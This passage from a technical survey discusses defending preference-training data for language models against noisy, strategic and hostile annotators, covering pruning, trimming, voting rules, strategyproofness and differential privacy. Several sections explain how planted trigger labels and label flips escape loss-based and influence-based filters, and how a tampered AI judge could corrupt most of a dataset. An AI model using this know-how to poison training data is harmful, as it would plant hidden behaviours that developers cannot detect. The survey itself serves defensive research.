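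A developer could also use influence scores to correct a labeler. In a simulation, Min and colleagues gave an expert and a novice different weights for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They identified the novice's most helpful and most harmful labels by their influence on the expert's validation set, then used those labels to adjust the novice's weights. Agreement with the expert improved by 15.8%. However, both simulated labelers scored the individual qualities identically, which real people wouldn't do.

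### Does pruning improve the model?

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested whether deleting harmful comparisons improves a reward model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries, with the original posts removed to save computation, and ranked the training data by influence on 100 validation comparisons. Deleting the 10% that looked most harmful and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test comparisons, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

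Ranking comparisons by the simple dot product was no better than random deletion at finding harmful ones, though it was better than the full method at finding helpful ones. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature helps distinguish a label that strongly contradicts the rest of the data from one that is merely noisy.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, question whether the labels with the most helpful scores are the best ones to keep. They used the dot-product shortcut to divide 5,000 UltraFeedback comparisons into three equal groups, then continued DPO training separately on each. The group with the most harmful scores made the model worse on held-out comparisons. The group with the most helpful scores improved it briefly, but then the test loss rose because the model was widening a few margins in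 ways that worsened many others. Only the middle group improved the model steadily.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the truncated influence function, discards the comparisons with the highest and lowest influence scores. They argue that a very high score can mean overfitting to the validation labels, which are subjective. The method is also related to Trim-K, because a dot product can be extreme in either direction only if the comparison has a large gradient. Discarding both ends therefore tends to remove comparisons with high leverage, whether or not their labels are correct.

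Calculating influence for those 5,000 comparisons took about ten hours on one graphics processor for a model with a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues replaced influence with two quantities that don't require gradients. One is the model's margin on the comparison. The other is the difference between the model's loss and that of a second model trained on the validation set. Keeping only comparisons in the middle range of both quantities took five minutes.

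For Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO, this rule kept 64% of UltraFeedback. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model from before preference training on UltraFeedback's test prompts:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All comparisons | 77.6% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4 scores | 80.6% |
| 64% chosen by a reward model | 82.7% |
| 64% chosen by the new rule | 84.0% |
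| Only the comparisons the rule discarded | 64.3% |

Across several models and benchmarks, the average gain over full training was 13.6%. The selected comparisons overlapped less between model families than within one, which supports the paper's claim that a comparison's value depends on the model. The gains are much larger than in the summary experiment, but these tests measured general quality on an ordinary dataset, so they don't show that the rule would remove labels planted by an attacker.

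### How many labels in real datasets are wrong?

Fujisawa and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels with Hölder-DPO, whose loss gives little weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. Using Phi-2 as the base model, they estimated that about 25% of the labels in the unaltered Anthropic HH data were wrong, the highest share among the three datasets they examined.

In Min and colleagues' study, human judges reviewed a random sample of 100 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH, which allows a rough check of the 25% estimate. They called 13% of the labels wrong (with an uncertainty range of about 8% to 21%) and another 18% ties. The 25% estimate is therefore probably too high for plain mistakes, but plausible if it also includes some comparisons with no clear winner.

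Fujisawa and colleagues found similar evidence when they inspected the labels they removed. Many concerned requests that a model should refuse, but both responses supplied the information anyway. Annotators had to choose between two bad answers and did so inconsistently.

Removing the flagged comparisons improved the win rate of every training method tested. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data, so a robust loss may be more useful for choosing what to delete than for training the final model. But the deleted comparisons include hard cases as well as errors, and a win rate on typical prompts may not measure any decline in how the model handles requests it should refuse.

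### Trimming can leave no finite answer

Deleting the labels to which a model assigns the lowest probability can exaggerate reward gaps even when no labels are corrupted, a flaw statisticians have known about for decades. Suppose A beats B in 90 of 100 uncorrupted comparisons, which gives a fitted reward gap of 2.2. The least likely labels are the ten wins for B, and deleting them makes the fitted gap infinite because every remaining label favors A.

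Čížek (2006), in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, shows that the problem is general. A logistic fit is finite only if the yes and no outcomes overlap, and trimming the least likely observations tends to remove this overlap. Even when the fit is finite, it is biased, because at the true parameters the deleted labels would have offset the remaining ones.

Mandal and colleagues' method trims in this way, fitting a reward model to the share of comparisons that the model explains best. It needs a limit on the size of the rewards to keep the fit finite. Cleaning a dataset with Hölder-DPO and then training with ordinary DPO on the rest carries the same risk of overconfidence.

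Čížek's remedy is a trimming rule that ignores the label. It takes the smaller of the model's probabilities for yes and no on each observation, then deletes the observations where this value is lowest. In a preference dataset, this would delete the pairs on which the model is most confident, whether or not the label agrees with the model. Čížek proves that the estimator approaches the true parameters as the amount of clean data grows. Trim-K also ignores labels, so neither method selectively deletes dissenting labels.

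The symmetric rule is wasteful, however. Čížek simulated samples of 100 observations, mislabelled 5% of them and moved their features either moderately or far from the rest. The trimmed fit kept 75 observations. The table gives the mean squared error:

| Method | Clean data | Moderate outliers | Distant outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic fit | 0.26 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Deletes distant observations | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
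| Symmetric trimming | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Weights based on symmetric trimming | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Symmetric trimming resisted both kinds of outlier, but its error on clean data was almost four times that of the ordinary fit. Using it only to set the weights for a second fit recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Trimming more data doesn't always give more protection. If the fit keeps $h$ of $n$ observations, an attacker who corrupts slightly more than $h/2$ observations can create enough pairs with identical features and opposite labels to force all the parameters to zero. The fit also can't tolerate more corrupted observations than the $n-h$ it deletes. These two limits are equal when the fit keeps two thirds of the data, so the breakdown point can't exceed one third.

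### Labels that look ordinary

In Čížek's simulation, deleting distant observations worked against distant outliers but did nothing against moderate ones. An attacker who knows the cutoff can keep corrupted data just within it. Methods that look for implausible labels similarly miss flipped labels on pairs whose options are close in quality.

A large enough attack can also change which labels look wrong. If flips turn an 80 to 20 split into 49 to 51, the model would learn the attacker's preference, and a filter that deletes every label the model disagrees with would leave only the labels that favor the attacker's choice.

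The targeted attack on Stanford Human Preferences shows a similar effect. Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to labels the model finds unlikely, ended with a divergence of 1.07, compared with 0.29 for ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues explain that once a model fits the attacked labels, the unaltered labels that contradict them become harder to fit and get less weight. rDPO did equally badly for another reason. It was given the true flip rate of 30% and was the best method against random flips, but at that rate its correction makes every flip 2.5 times as strong.

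Triggers are even harder to detect this way. In the earlier linear example, the trigger changes the weight on harmlessness from 2.2 to $-2.2$. After training, a planted label has a margin of 2.2, the same as an honest label that agrees with the majority, so its loss is not unusual.

Measuring influence on a validation set without the trigger doesn't expose the planted labels either. They affect only the weight on triggered prompts, while the honest data determine the weight on ordinary ones, so their exact influence on the validation loss is zero apart from a small effect of the training penalty. The dot-product shortcut would score them as harmful, because it ignores how the honest data keep the ordinary weight from moving, but it would give similar scores to honest mistakes about harmlessness. A validation set that contained the trigger would reveal the attack, but the developer would first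 have to guess the trigger.

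## Limiting the influence of each annotator

Robust losses and trimming work on one comparison at a time, so they don't stop a person from gaining influence by labeling many comparisons. Suppose 100 annotators label ten comparisons each and one more labels 1,000. Even if every label has the same small influence, the last annotator controls half of the dataset.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a model trained on pooled labels benefits or harms each person exactly as much, averaged over all prompts, as a lottery that draws one labeler for each prompt and follows that labeler's choice. A labeler's chance of being drawn equals their share of the labels, so the prolific annotator, who supplied half the labels, is drawn half the time. The result assumes linear rewards, the same mix of prompts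 in training and in use, and a model that picks responses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. A small $\beta$ sharpens those probabilities, so the model would almost always pick the response preferred by someone with clearly more than half of the labels.

Developers can give each annotator's labels the same total weight, which cuts the prolific annotator's share from 50% to about 1%. But if only that annotator labelled a particular subject, their labels still determine what the model learns about it.

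### How far one voter can move a score

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, study this problem for votes in which each person scores only a few of many items. They call a voting rule $L$-Lipschitz resilient if removing everything one voter reported changes each item's final score by at most $L$:

$$\big|\text{Vote}_a(\theta)-\text{Vote}_a(\theta_{-n})\big|\le L$$

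This must hold for every item $a$, every voter $n$ and every possible set of reported scores $\theta$, where $\theta_{-n}$ is $\theta$ without voter $n$'s scores. So $F$ malicious voters can move a score by at most $F\cdot L$. The limit depends on the number of malicious voters, not their share, so it holds even for an item that only malicious voters scored.

The median fails this test despite its high breakdown point. A breakdown point is a fraction of the raters, and when only one person has rated an item, that person is all of the raters and their score is the median. An attacker can look for such items, which are common when there are far more items than honest voters can score. The median also fails when a large electorate divides evenly between two distant scores, because one voter can then decide the result.

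Allouah and colleagues' replacement is the quadratically regularized median, which adds a penalty for distance from zero:

$$\arg\min_{z}\ \frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_{n}|z-\theta_n|$$

Each voter pulls the result $z$ toward their own score with strength 1, however far away that score is. The penalty pulls $z$ back toward zero with strength $z/L$, which is $2z$ when $L=0.5$. A lone voter who reports 1,000 therefore moves $z$ from 0 to 0.5, where the two pulls balance. Three honest voters who all report 5 pull with a combined strength of 3 and move $z$ only to 1.5.

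| Reported scores | Mean | Median | Regularized median, $L=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 5, 5, 5 and 1,000 | 254 | 5 | 2 |
| Ten scores of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten scores of 5 and one of 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 5 |

The proof resembles that of the bound for gradient descent on flipped labels, which divides the largest change in the gradient by the smallest curvature. Removing a voter changes the slope of the objective by at most 1, and the penalty keeps the objective's curvature at $1/L$ or more, so the minimum moves by at most $L$.

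The drawback is that items with few raters keep scores close to zero. An item with three honest ratings of 5 scores 1.5, while one with ten honest ratings of 3 scores 3, so the better item ranks lower. Raising $L$ to 5 would correct this, but a single malicious rater could then move the score of an item that nobody else has rated from 0 to 5.

Voters also use scales differently. Allouah and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of rules, rescaling each voter's scores separately can fail to recover preferences that all voters share when the voters score different items. Their algorithm, Mehestan, rescales each voter's scores by comparing them with those of others who scored the same items, and limits how much any voter can affect someone else's scale.

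Mehestan recovers unanimous preferences if enough voters score each item. The proof requires a number of voters per item proportional to $1/L$. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, it requires 256 voters per item when $L=0.5$ and 1,280 when $L=0.1$. In simulations with 150 voters, Mehestan with $L=0.1$ tolerated malicious voters better than a version that did not limit each voter's influence, and was only slightly less accurate when all voters were honest. But when voters scored very few items, a simple median of rescaled scores was more accurate than Mehestan.

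### Comparisons on Tournesol

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely, on a scale from −10 to 10. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that has turned these comparisons into scores since September 2023. At the time of the paper, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. The average video appeared in about 11 comparisons, so many videos had few raters.

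Solidago fits a separate generalised Bradley–Terry model to each user's comparisons, so a user who compares one video with 50 others has a single score for it. Solidago then puts all users' scores on a common scale, using the 100 most active users with sufficient trust as the standard, and combines the scores for each video.

For this last step, Solidago uses a version of the regularized median with $L=0.1$ that targets the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the 50th. A video that half the users love and half hate therefore gets a low score, while one that nearly everyone likes scores well. (The formula in the paper swaps the upward and downward pulls, which would favour divisive videos.) Hoang and colleagues prove that one user with full voting weight can move a video's score by at most 0.1 in this step. For scores near zero, that is about 10 points on the displayed scale from −100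 to 100.

A limit on each user's influence doesn't stop someone who can open 1,000 accounts. Tournesol trusts users whose email address comes from a domain where fake accounts are hard to create, such as the World Health Organization's. Trusted users can vouch for others, but trust shrinks as it passes from one user to the next. Removing one user's vouches changes the total trust of all users by at most four times that user's own trust, no matter how many accounts they vouched for.

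Solidago still gives some weight to insufficiently trusted accounts, but for each video this extra weight is at most 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of the people who rated it. If ten fully trusted users have rated a video, 1,000 fake accounts together get no more weight than three fully trusted users and can move the video's score by at most 0.3.

Simulations showed the same trade-off as for Mehestan, with a larger $L$ giving more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy. Tournesol also has an easier task than a developer of language models, because it scores a fixed list of videos, whereas a reward model must score responses that no one has rated. So developers would have to combine what each annotator's labels imply about features of responses, such as accuracy or length.

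### When lying pays

Some annotators want to steer the model toward their own tastes but not to damage it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators have a reason to act strategically once they understand how their labels are combined. For example, when a reward model ranks responses by total wins, someone who prefers B to A and A to C can help B by marking C as better than A.

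Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method strategyproof if no labeler can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other labelers do. They prove that two existing methods are not strategyproof. One maximises the average reward across labelers, and the other maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler.

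One labeler can change which answer wins by misreporting their preferences. Suppose ten labelers judge answers, and none cares about emojis. Nine give accuracy a value of 1, and the tenth gives it −1. One answer has a unit of accuracy, and the other has an emoji instead. If everyone is honest, the average value of accuracy is 0.8 and the accurate answer wins. If the tenth labeler instead always chooses answers with emojis, a Bradley–Terry fit to that labeler's data turns this consistency into a large value for emojis, say 10, and the average value of an emoji becomes 1. The emoji answer now wins, as the tenth labeler wanted, and the average true reward falls from 0.8 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same strategy to prove that one labeler can reduce the average reward almost to zero when the best policy would earn nearly the maximum.

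A strategyproof method, under which no labeler can gain by lying, can produce a much lower average reward than the best possible. A classic theorem about voting implies that such a method must, in essence, follow one fixed labeler's preferences or choose between two options fixed in advance. Suppose it follows one of ten labelers, who values response A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, with an average value of 0.1, although B's average is almost 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data.

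Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof if labelers always choose the response they prefer, which seems to conflict with the result above. In their setting, the model acts like a randomly drawn labeler, so each labeler does best by choosing their favourite on every prompt, and those who already do so cannot gain by exaggerating. Someone who honestly chooses A only 60% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model supposes, could gain by choosing it every time. This lottery counts a mild preference as much as a strong one, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare, although the loss was limited in the four real datasets they examined.

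### The median of separate reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues give up strict strategyproofness and instead limit how much a labeler can gain by lying. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a Bradley–Terry model to each labeler's data separately by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), which gives one list of feature weights per labeler. Around each list, it defines a region of weights that are also consistent with that labeler's data. For every way of choosing one list from each region, it takes the median of each feature's weight across labelers. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward over these medians.

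In the emoji example, nine of the ten labelers have a weight of zero for emojis, so the median is zero whatever the tenth reports, and the accurate answer scores higher.

With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each of $k$ labelers, the proof limits what labeler $i$ can gain by lying to a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The factor $\kappa_i$ is larger when that labeler's comparisons say little about some features. Guarantees on a policy's quality often need data only about the features that matter to a good policy. This one needs data about every feature a policy could affect, because a lie could push the policy in any direction.

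The method therefore needs a lot of data from each labeler. If feature vectors have limited length and a labeler's comparisons cover the features evenly, $\kappa_i$ grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, so the bound is roughly $d/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 comparisons per labeler for ten features and 100 million for 1,000 features. Adding labelers doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed from each one. It brings the median closer to the average preference if the two coincide in the wider population, but the bound on the policy's shortfall also contains a term that grows in proportion to $k$ unless each labeler supplies more data.

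The proof also assumes that a policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others, but real responses involve trade-offs. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. A saboteur who sincerely prefers harmful answers can also do damage without lying, so a guarantee that annotators can't gain by lying doesn't protect against them.

### Privacy for a whole annotator

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from a trained model. It does this by limiting how much that person's data can change the model, so it also limits what a hostile annotator can do. Let $M$ be a randomised training method, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ only in one annotator's labels. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, require that for every set $O$ of possible models,

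$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\eta}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

As before, $\eta$ is the privacy level, with smaller values giving more privacy, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. If $O$ is the set of models that help with dangerous requests, one annotator can raise the probability of getting a model in $O$ from $p$ to at most $e^\eta p + \delta$.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, analyse attacks on several records at once. Each changed record can multiply the chance by $e^\eta$ again, so $k$ records can multiply it by $e^{k\eta}$. The same argument applies to annotators if the guarantee covers everything each annotator labelled. The table shows the highest possible chance of a dangerous model when that chance is 0.1% with honest labels and $\delta=0$:

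| Privacy level | 1 hostile annotator | 3 hostile annotators | 7 hostile annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta=0.1$ | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.20% |
| $\eta=1$ | 0.27% | 2.0% | no limit |
| $\eta=3$ | 2.0% | no limit | no limit |
| $\eta=8$ | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Lipschitz resilience weakens more slowly, since seven voters can do at most seven times the damage of one. Allouah and colleagues relate the two guarantees by showing that adding random noise in proportion to $L/\eta$ to a Lipschitz-resilient score makes it private for each voter. They state this for a whole list of scores, but that much noise is enough for only one. Protecting a voter who affects 300 published scores equally well would take far more noise.

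Privacy for single labels doesn't automatically protect a person who supplies many. If a developer uses random flipping to give someone with $m$ labels an overall privacy level of $\eta$, each label must have a level of $\eta/m$. With 50 labels and $\eta=8$, the developer must flip 46% of them and needs about 160 times as much data for the same precision. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary DPO with privacy for each record, but leaves protection of whole users to future work.

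AUP-RLHF, an algorithm by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, averages the gradients of each user's labels at each training step, so a user counts once however many labels they gave. It then drops users whose average is far from most others, combines the rest and adds noise, without flipping any labels.

They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 labels per user. With a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters, the trained policy beat the model from before preference training 63% of the time at $\eta=8$ but only 39% at $\eta=3$, where every other private method they tried also stayed below 50%. At $\eta=8$, however, one annotator could in theory multiply a risk by almost 3,000. In this experiment, no tested setting gave both a useful model and a strong guarantee against hostile annotators.

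Actual protection may be better than the guarantee. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on private learners and found that the attacks did less damage than the theory allows, though better attacks might do more. Extra noise can also be counterproductive because it makes the model less accurate. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) found that, in models trained jointly by many users, more privacy put tighter limits on an attack's overall effect but didn't always let the researchers certify more individual predictions.

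AUP-RLHF's guarantee covers only the labels and treats prompts and responses as public, so an annotator who can also write prompts could still plant a trigger phrase.

### Collusion and shared AI judges

Colluding annotators weaken all of these limits to different degrees. Their effects add up under Lipschitz resilience, and the limits multiply under differential privacy. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee covers only one liar at a time. The median still offers some protection. If 100 honest labelers have weights spread evenly from 0.01 to 1.00, the median is 0.505, and 20 colluders who all report a huge weight raise it to 0.605. But if the honest labelers divide almost evenly between two distant weights, two colluders can switch the median from one to the other.

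Annotators can act as a group without planning to. If many of them secretly ask the same chatbot which response is better, the dataset will mostly contain that chatbot's opinions under many people's names. A limit per account would treat these opinions as independent.

Many developers openly use an AI judge, which may label most of a dataset. Suppose the judge supplies 90,000 labels and 100 people supply 100 each. In the lottery that describes pooled training, the judge decides 90% of prompts, and a small $\beta$ raises that share further. Anyone who tampers with the judge's instructions can corrupt all 90,000 labels at once, and even a judge that nobody has tampered with may have a consistent bias, such as favoring long answers.

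Counting the judge as one annotator among 101 would limit this damage but waste nearly all of its labels. Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Ten copies of one model with different prompts are closer to one annotator than to ten, and models from different companies may share biases because they were trained on similar text.

### What minorities lose

Limiting each annotator's influence also reduces the influence of people who have good reasons to disagree. In the earlier case, five doctors disagree with 95 other annotators about a fluent medical answer that recommends a dangerous dose. Suppose the 95 rate it 1 point better than the plainer answer, and the doctors rate it 100 points worse. The mean difference is −4.05, so the plainer answer ranks higher, but the median and the regularized median with $L=0.5$ are both 1, which puts the dangerous answer first.

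AUP-RLHF is even harsher. Suppose users fall into two groups, with similar gradients within each group and very different ones between them. If the smaller group makes up 10% of users, the algorithm drops all of them at every step. If it makes up 20%, the users' gradients differ too much to pass a check the algorithm runs before averaging, and training will probably stop.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose welfare floors to protect minorities. The developer maximises total welfare while ensuring that no one ends up below a chosen level, such as what they would get from a model that picks responses at random. This gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. On preferences from 2,387 annotators of chatbot responses, the floors protected everyone but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of that loss.

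A hostile annotator can abuse such a floor. If 999 people share the same preferences and one person reports the exact opposite, anything that benefits the 999 appears to harm the one. If the floor is set at the level of a random model, the developer then can't do better than random for anyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method also allows floors for groups, which would be harder for one person to abuse if the developer checks who belongs to each group, for example by verifying that everyone in a group of doctors is a doctor.
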